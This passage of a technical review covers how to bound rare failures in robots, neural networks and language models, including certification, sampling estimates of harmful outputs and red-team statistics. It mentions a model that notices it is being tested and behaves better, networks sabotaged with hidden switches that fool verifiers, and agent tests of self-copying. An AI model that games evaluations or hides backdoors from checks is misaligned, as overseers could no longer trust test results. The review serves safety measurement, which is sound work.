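*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) uses formulas like this for underwater robots that turn valves. Deriving the formula takes most of the computing, so this happens before the mission. The robot then only has to put in new numbers as it gathers data, and it can abort if the risk gets too high.

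Their intervals can widen as well as narrow. Suppose the engineer gives her belief about e the same weight as 10 to 100 observed attempts. If the robot then makes 10 errors in 100 attempts, her interval narrows to between 0.075 and 0.125. If it makes 40 errors, the interval widens to between 0.23 and 0.38, a sign that her belief and the data disagree. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference for catastrophic failures, which engineers rarely see often enough to count.

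### Checking every input in a region

A Markov chain works when engineers can describe a system with a manageable number of states. They can't do this for a *neural network* that recognises pedestrians. Such a network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. In the most common design, it outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers can still prove things about the network because they know its arithmetic exactly.

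Proofs about neural networks usually concern *robustness*, which means that every input within some distance of a given one gets the same label. This matters because an attacker can often change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice.

A toy network with one input, x, shows how such proofs work. One neuron outputs x. Another outputs x − 0.3 or 0, whichever is larger. The network outputs the first value minus the second, and an engineer wants to prove that the result is never negative when x is between 0 and 1.

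*Bound propagation* works out the range of each neuron in turn. The first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.7, so the output lies between −0.7 and 1. This range is correct but too loose to prove that the output is never negative. Its lower end combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest, which can't occur together because both neurons depend on the same x. A solver can consider the second neuron's two cases separately. The output is x when that neuron is off and x − (x − 0.3) = 0.3 when it is on. Neither is negative, so the proof succeeds.

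But the number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them. Many verifiers therefore split the region into parts and first try bounds that take little computation on each part. A faster method calculates an upper limit on how quickly the network's outputs can change as the input changes. If the winning label's lead is greater than this limit multiplied by a given distance, no input within that distance can get a different label. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that the check takes milliseconds per input and that researchers have applied it to networks with billions of weights.

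These proofs involve no randomness and cover even the inputs an attacker would choose, but they don't show that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an image can receive a certificate even after an attacker has altered it. A network that labelled every photograph "cat" would be perfectly robust, so even a network with a certificate for every image could have a high probability of failure on demand. The certificates are also unlikely to cover a rotated photograph, because the usual measure of distance adds up changes to individual pixels.

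### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. For example, a computer that adds 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracts 2²⁴ gets 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, which has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was right 98 per cent of the time in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.1 per cent of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed a switch that depended on a different precision from its own.

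Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change a neural network's output. Another network, running on a graphics processor, was right 98 per cent of the time when it handled ten images at once but only 0.1 per cent when it handled one. All eight verifiers detected this change in behaviour, but they all missed a harder version.

These networks were sabotaged, so Murray looked for the same problem in three normally trained ones. The certifier he tested was itself formally verified and used exact arithmetic. He found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter, and none at the distances people normally use.

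Murray then altered the weights of the digit-reading network to add a million to every neuron in one layer and cancel it in the next. This would change almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer the large numbers cause rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, he found a nearby image that got a different label.

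He solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requiring the winning label to lead by that much more. The new check rejects every certificate he had refuted and still takes milliseconds. He proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier he ran is an unverified Python program. For most networks, rounding is probably a minor worry unless the supplier is dishonest, but a buyer who needs a certificate may not want to assume that the supplier is honest.

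### Adding noise and taking a vote

*Randomized smoothing* gives a robustness guarantee without any analysis of the network's insides. The user adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the image to change the winner. If the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half, the winner stays the same within a distance of

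R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with probability p below it. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius R is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change a thousand pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. Cohen and colleagues showed that this can reduce the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) but no lower, which is above one half as long as r is less than R.

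The only randomness is the noise, which the user generates, so she knows its distribution and can make the samples independent. Testers of a shutdown system would love to know as much about its demands. But she can't calculate p exactly for a neural network. She has to estimate it from samples, and this limits the radius even when every sample agrees. If n samples all give the same label, the lower confidence bound on p is α^(1/n), where α is the chance she accepts of certifying too large a radius. This is the zero-failure bound behind the rule of three. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the largest radius she can certify is:

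| Samples, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A network that gave every possible image the same label would have an infinite radius, but 100,000 samples could certify a radius of only 1.91. Using a million samples would increase the certified radius by about 0.25.

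More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12 per cent at a radius of 3. Ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent for the network used at the smaller radius and 44 per cent for the one used at the larger. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. At α = 0.001, up to 50 of those certificates could be wrong on average.

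The certificate also describes the vote that infinitely many noisy copies would produce. In use, the program can process only a limited number of copies, so it sometimes has to decline to answer. It declined on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker may be able to make it decline much more often without changing the winning answer.

### Sets of answers

Smoothing and region proofs are about stability. *Conformal prediction* is about being right. Instead of a single answer, the program gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

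1. Collect n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Choose an error rate α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The k-th lowest score is the threshold.
3. For a new input, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th lowest score. The score of the correct answer to a new input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 0.9 probability of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set includes the correct answer. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets.

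The argument requires the examples to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card affects what can come next. If a hospital calibrates a program on last year's scans and then buys a new scanner, the new scans may not be exchangeable with the old ones, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

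The coverage guarantee is also only an average over cases. Suppose that 90 per cent of the hospital's patients are adults, and that the set always contains the right diagnosis for adults and never for children. The coverage is still 90 per cent, as guaranteed. The hospital can fix this by calibrating separately for children, if it has enough labelled scans of them. But Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee the coverage for every individual case without further assumptions.

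The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a user calibrates only once and may draw unrepresentative examples. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the actual coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent.

### An error rate of one in a million

For very small error rates, the calibration rule needs a lot of data. The threshold is the k-th lowest of n scores, so k can't be larger than n. That requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or

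n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For α = 10⁻⁶, n must be at least 999,999. With fewer examples, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer, so its error rate is exactly zero but it is useless.

A calibration set of 999,999 examples guarantees an error rate of at most one in a million only on average. The threshold is the highest score in the set, and the chance that the true error rate exceeds one in a million is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^999,999, or about 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in a million, the user needs about three million examples, in line with the rule of three. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls this stronger kind of claim a calibration-conditional certificate.

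*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) seeks flood forecasts that are almost never too low, using too few records to calibrate them in the usual way. It fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it beyond the data. This gives finite intervals, and in the paper's tests it did better than the standard method. But the guarantee now depends on the curve having the right shape where there is no data to check it, an assumption the standard method avoids.

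*Conformal risk control* extends the method from errors to other losses, such as the fraction of a tumour that a program fails to mark on a scan. The program has a setting that makes it more cautious, for example by marking more of the scan. If the largest possible loss is B, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the standard rule as choosing the least cautious setting for which

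[n / (n + 1)] × (average loss on the calibration examples) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If B is 1 and the program made no mistakes in calibration, the left side is still 1/(n + 1), so α = 10⁻⁶ again requires 999,999 examples. The rule also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for cases where it can.

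### Certificates for regulators

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but sets no acceptable failure rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a procedure in which a public authority first chooses the highest acceptable failure probability and the conditions it applies to. The developer then tests the system on random samples from those conditions. Testing doesn't require seeing inside the model, so a company could keep its design secret.

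Their example is a car's emergency braking system that must fail no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour. For the final bound they use *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. After n samples, the true failure rate is at most

observed rate + √[ln(1/α) / 2n]

with confidence 1 − α. Levy and Perl write that developers can calculate n in advance for 99 per cent confidence, but they don't give the answer. Even with no failures, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At a million images a second, that would take some 73,000 years. The exact zero-failure bound needs only 4.6 billion samples, or 77 minutes at the same speed. Importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards, might need fewer still. And since a camera takes many images an hour, the target for each image would have to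 be well below 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl use a tool called RoMA to estimate the failure probability near each image. It makes small random changes to the image, fits a bell curve to the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer, and uses the curve to estimate the chance of a failure. In one test on text with typing errors, it estimated a robustness of 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61. That estimate is good enough for many purposes, but its error is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

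Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits. The bell curve often doesn't fit when the input is text, and the formal guarantee then fails. Random samples can miss a narrow region where the network goes badly wrong. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the chosen range. They also note that Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that developers might have to abandon systems that are safe enough.

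The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, the exact confidence bound for a count of failures, avoids much of that waste. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test controllers that learned by trial and error and whose sellers keep the details secret. Each controller ran 10,000 simulated episodes. An episode counted as a failure if the controller broke a safety limit or didn't complete its task, because otherwise a controller could look safe by giving up early. A controller passed if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence.

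Only two of twelve combinations of controller and simulated robot passed, even without added noise. One controller failed its task in 1.5 per cent of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8 per cent. Another failed in 4.6 per cent of episodes, which is below the threshold, but it didn't pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 per cent.

GS and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the controllers' average reward, but these bounds were much looser. One controller averaged 21.7, while the guaranteed minimum for its average was −278. The inequality uses only the range of possible rewards, which is about 20,000 here. Their certificates also rest entirely on simulations, which they reset between episodes to keep the results independent. They say the method still needs to be tested in a real deployment.

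No finite number of samples can support a claim of zero failures, so anyone using these sampling methods has to choose an acceptable level of error. This usually means choosing both a failure rate and a chance that the bound is wrong. GS and colleagues accepted a failure rate of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that the bound was wrong. Both may be reasonable for comparing simulated robots, but few people would accept them for a car's brakes. Levy and Perl want an authority to set the failure rate publicly before any testing. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting some deaths in exchange for faster travel. They say no major jurisdiction has yet set such a rate for high-risk AI.

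## How are rare harmful outputs of language models estimated?

An output that a language model gives once in a million queries will appear about once a day on average if the model receives a million queries a day. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so the same rate would mean about 2,500 such outputs daily. A safety test of 10,000 queries would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no such output.

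Language models usually choose each token at random, using probabilities that they calculate from the text so far. The same query can therefore get a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. In the formula for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), r(x), the chance that the answer to query x is harmful, therefore replaces F(x), which could only be 0 or 1:

pfd = Σ P(x) · r(x).

It is hard for r(x) to be exactly zero. The standard last step of the calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so in exact arithmetic every text has some chance of appearing, including harmful ones. That chance may be extremely small, such as 10⁻³⁰⁰ for a particular text of 100 tokens that each have a probability of one in a thousand. However, many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing, which makes some texts impossible. For a developer, knowing how large r(x) is matters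 more than knowing whether it is exactly zero.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Each model first gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token. It then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, and another language model judged which answers were harmful.

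| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests rose from 5 to about 232. An evaluator who saw only the first column would think Llama-3.1-8B was as safe as Qwen2.5-7B.

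With so many answers, even a very good judge could produce high figures by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have at least one answer flagged for 63 per cent of requests. This judge seems to have done better, since the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9 per cent. If false alarms were equally common for every model, they could explain at most 17.9 per cent of requests, so most of the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B would still be real.

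For each request that never got a harmful answer, the rule of three still allows an r(x) of up to 0.0003.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a small r(x) directly takes a lot of answers. If r(x) is 10⁻⁴, an estimate with a typical error of 9 per cent needs about 1.25 million. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing answers from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often, then correcting for the alteration. The estimate from k answers is

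(1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the i-th answer, p(xᵢ) is its probability under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered one. The judge sets h(xᵢ) to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that only one answer is harmful, and that the original model gives it with probability 10⁻⁴ and the altered model with probability 0.2. In 500 answers from the altered model, it appears about 100 times. Each appearance is weighted by 10⁻⁴/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 10⁻⁴, which matches the original model's probability. The typical error is about 9 per cent, and sampling from the original model would take about 1.25 million answers to achieve the same accuracy.

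Real models can give many different harmful answers, and the altered model may give some of them even less often than the original does. Suppose there are two harmful answers, A and B, with probabilities of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ under the original model, for a total of 10⁻⁴. The altered model gives A with probability 0.2 but B with probability only 10⁻⁵. In 99.5 per cent of tests with 500 answers, B never appears and the estimate is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low. In the other 0.5 per cent, B appears, counts as 4, and raises the estimate to about 0.008, which is 80 times too high. Over many tests the estimates average to the true value, so statisticians call the method *unbiased*, but a single test will almost certainly give an underestimate.

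If the altered model could never give B, even the average would be too low. Angell and colleagues prevent this by blending the altered model with the original, so any answer the original can give remains possible. They also compare several altered models on a sample of the requests and choose the one whose estimates should vary least.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering users and making up facts, though the tests covered only 20 queries for each.

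The comparison leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. These make up 82 per cent of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, and they most need a better method. Angell and colleagues report a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Checking that figure directly would take trillions of answers, so it can be trusted only if the altered model produced the kinds of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give.

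The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions and on models that answer without reasoning first. They describe how to extend it to conversations and reasoning models but have not tested these extensions.

### Sampling from the original model

Liu and colleagues use *weighted ensemble*, a method that samples from the original model instead of an altered one. It generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, then divides each group's total weight among the answers now in it to keep the estimate unbiased.

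For example, 1,000 unfinished answers each start with a weight of 0.001, and ten seem to be heading towards something harmful. The method copies these ten until there are 500, which share their total weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each. It reduces the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining 0.99. If five of the copies end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 10⁻⁴. Choosing the wrong ten wouldn't bias the estimate, but it would waste the effort.

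Liu and colleagues report that their method has smaller errors than Angell and colleagues' on several tasks, but the evidence is weak. In one test, a tiny model wrote children's stories, and about 13 of roughly a million direct samples turned toxic. That gives a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, but with so few toxic stories, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Both methods' average estimates fall within that range.

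The spread between runs is more informative. By that measure, each sample in the best version of weighted ensemble was worth about two direct samples. Each sample in Angell and colleagues' method was worth about 0.6 direct samples, which would make the method worse than direct sampling here, although they might have set it up better themselves. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensemble had errors of 14 to 26 per cent, against 31 to 129 per cent for Angell and colleagues' method. But in two of the three categories, at least 2.6 per cent of answers were harmful, so direct sampling with the same budget would probably have done just as well.

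Liu and colleagues' stronger result came from changing what counts as harmful. They estimated the chance of a very toxic story, then lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the same samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 3 per cent off for the original definition but 58 per cent too low for the broadest one, because its altered model concentrated on the worst stories and rarely wrote milder ones like answer B in the example. Most versions of weighted ensemble stayed within 3 per cent. Safety rules change often, so a developer who wants to reuse old samples has a good reason to prefer weighted ensemble.

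### From a thousand queries to a million

The value of r(x) for one wording of a request is a poor guide to its value for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst rewording. If a user were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the worst one alone would make the average chance at least 1 per cent.

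The risk in use therefore depends heavily on the few worst queries, which a small test may not include. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst queries will be. They measure r(x) for a few hundred or a thousand queries and look at the ten highest values. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies record floods and similar events, suggests how such values grow with sample size. In the form they use, the negative logarithm of the highest r(x) shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold.

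Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest r(x) is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Roughly speaking, the tenth-highest is what a tester would expect as the highest among 100 queries. The exponent went from 6 to 4, so each further factor of ten should multiply it by two thirds:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.002 |
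| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 0.065 |

None of the 1,000 queries had more than a 0.01 per cent chance of a harmful answer, but one query in a million is forecast to have a 6.5 per cent chance.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries asking Claude models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest r(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest value among 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

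Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that can be calculated without sampling. A model could give the same dangerous information in other words, and the test would miss it. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of when the highest r(x) would exceed one half were correct 75 per cent of the time.

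The forecasts depend on very few data points. If the highest value in the example had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about six times lower. Fitting the line to the ten highest values reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the curve where the theory applies.

More seriously, the method assumes people will send the same kinds of queries in use as in the test, but attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues say they studied only changes in the number of queries, not the kind. They also never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as in the test, since they had to run the larger set to check the forecast. They hope the same line will extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this.

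### Scoring estimates of one in a billion

Much of this work goes back to Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). In their setup, the model always chooses the most likely next token, so the randomness comes from the input. They fed random strings to models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would come out. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model. They then tested each estimation method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, allowing it only 65,536 runs of the model.

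Importance sampling did best. The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. The better of its two versions splits these numbers into two parts and pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works only if the two parts are independent, and they usually aren't fully independent.

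Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that number. If the trigger for a model's bad behaviour is just as hard to find, searching will fail, but a method that uses the model's internal workings might still estimate the probability.

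Comparing such methods requires a way to score their errors. Wu and Hilton's score for an estimate q of a true probability p is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of exactly zero scores infinity, and the search methods often returned zero because they found nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a new model doesn't have.

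*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) introduces a score for probability estimates that stays finite at a probability of zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It also proposes an estimation method that splits the rare event into stages. If each of eight stages has a one in ten chance, given that the previous one has happened, the whole event has a probability of 10⁻⁸, yet no single stage is hard to measure.

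On Wu and Hilton's models, the best method depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and equally well on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the older extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency may be useful to a developer looking for catastrophic failures but a drawback for one who has to investigate every alarm.

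These experiments differ greatly from chatbot use because the models are tiny, the inputs are random strings, and the "failure" is a single token, which a developer could simply block. The smallest true probabilities are also uncertain, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts methods from statistical physics to whole texts, describes the field as in its infancy.

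### When a safety test finds nothing

Developers more often test a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts and report how many produced harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what they may conclude if the answer is none. With 520 prompts, the size of a popular test set called AdvBench, the 95 per cent bound on the harm rate is 0.57 per cent. A test of 313 prompts would miss a harm rate of 0.1 per cent 73 per cent of the time. The chance of missing a problem entirely falls slowly as tests get larger:

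| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are useless. If a developer wants to know whether a harm rate is 1 per cent or has fallen to 0.5 per cent, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, since a rate of 1 per cent should have produced about five. But when the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

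The number of prompts can also overstate the evidence, because test designers often write many versions of the same prompt. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the bound rises to about 1.1 per cent.

Estimates also depend on whether a report counts prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers. The figures can therefore be used to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer, but not how often a user would see one.

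Experts who attack a model and adapt to its answers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to raise the odds as much, if unsafe models had a harm rate of 0.1 per cent and safe ones 0.05 per cent. But if the team also broke 85 per cent of safe models, its failure would raise the odds by only half. To measure these success rates, a developer must test the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no developers report doing so. The whole attack also counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses.

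### Tasks with several steps

Developers also test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up a copy of itself on another computer. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so testers may divide it into milestones and start the agent several times at each one. In one such study from 2024, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask how many attempts in real use such a record can support. They want to be 97.5 per cent confident that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task, and they count each try at one milestone as an attempt. If all four milestones are equally hard, 40 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 0.088 at each milestone.

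Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the start. It then needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. With B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × 6 × 10⁻⁵.

This stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the limit also holds if the milestones differ in difficulty. A longer computer calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

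If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes to finish. With a 0.088 chance of success at each milestone, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8 per cent in 10 attempts and 1.2 per cent in 11, so the same failure-free record supports only 10 attempts. In 169 attempts, such an agent would be almost certain to finish.

A developer who reports only that the agent never passed a milestone leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the agent keeps its progress. Many real tasks probably lie between keeping all progress and losing all of it, since an agent can save a file or keep a stolen password but may lose access when someone notices it.

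Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. This assumption fails if successes share a cause. Suppose that in 10 per cent of campaigns the agent has a tool that lets it complete every step, and that otherwise it always fails. It would then have a 10 per cent success rate on each milestone tested separately. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 1 per cent, but the agent would complete both in 10 per cent of campaigns. It might also find a way to skip a milestone, or reach one in a better position than the testers had prepared.

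### Judges, prompts and models that notice the test

All the methods that examine free text need someone, or something, to decide which answers are harmful. With thousands or millions of answers, that is usually another language model. If the true harm rate is θ, and the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate is

s · θ + f · (1 − θ).

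*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for cases where a language model judges whether answers are correct. For rare harms, false alarms distort the estimate most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate is 0.1 per cent and the judge catches 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless items. The measured rate is then 0.19 per cent, nearly twice the true rate.

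*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from answers that people have labelled, then solving the formula for θ. This works well for common errors. But to measure a harm rate of one in a million, a developer would need to know that f is well below one in a million. By the rule of three, people would have to check more than three million harmless answers to establish that. Having people check only the answers that the judge flags is much easier. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed.

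Missed harms are a particular problem when a test finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that handle transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people identified. If a judge like that finds no harmful answers, the true rate can't be bounded from that result alone. It can be bounded if human checks show what share of harmful answers the judge catches. If the share is a fifth, a clean test of 520 prompts gives an upper bound of about 2.9 per cent, instead of the 0.57 per cent it would give if the judge missed nothing.

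The choice of prompts is harder to correct. Kaur compared two popular test sets with about 9,000 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, since the tests imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But there is no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say whether the test prompts resemble those either. A test that finds no harmful outputs therefore bounds the harm rate only for prompts like the ones in the test.

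A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Taking more samples doesn't correct this, because they all have the same bias. Importance sampling doesn't correct it either, because it estimates how the original model would answer the test prompt rather than a real user.

Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive in use, even if only with a tiny probability, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output over the whole distribution. Suppose that one input in a million looks enough like real use to change the model's behaviour, and that the model then produces a catastrophic output one time in a thousand. The overall probability would be 10⁻⁹. That is at the limit of what the best methods can estimate for a single token from a four-layer model, and their estimates are still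 often wrong.

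## What if the argument for the bound is itself wrong?

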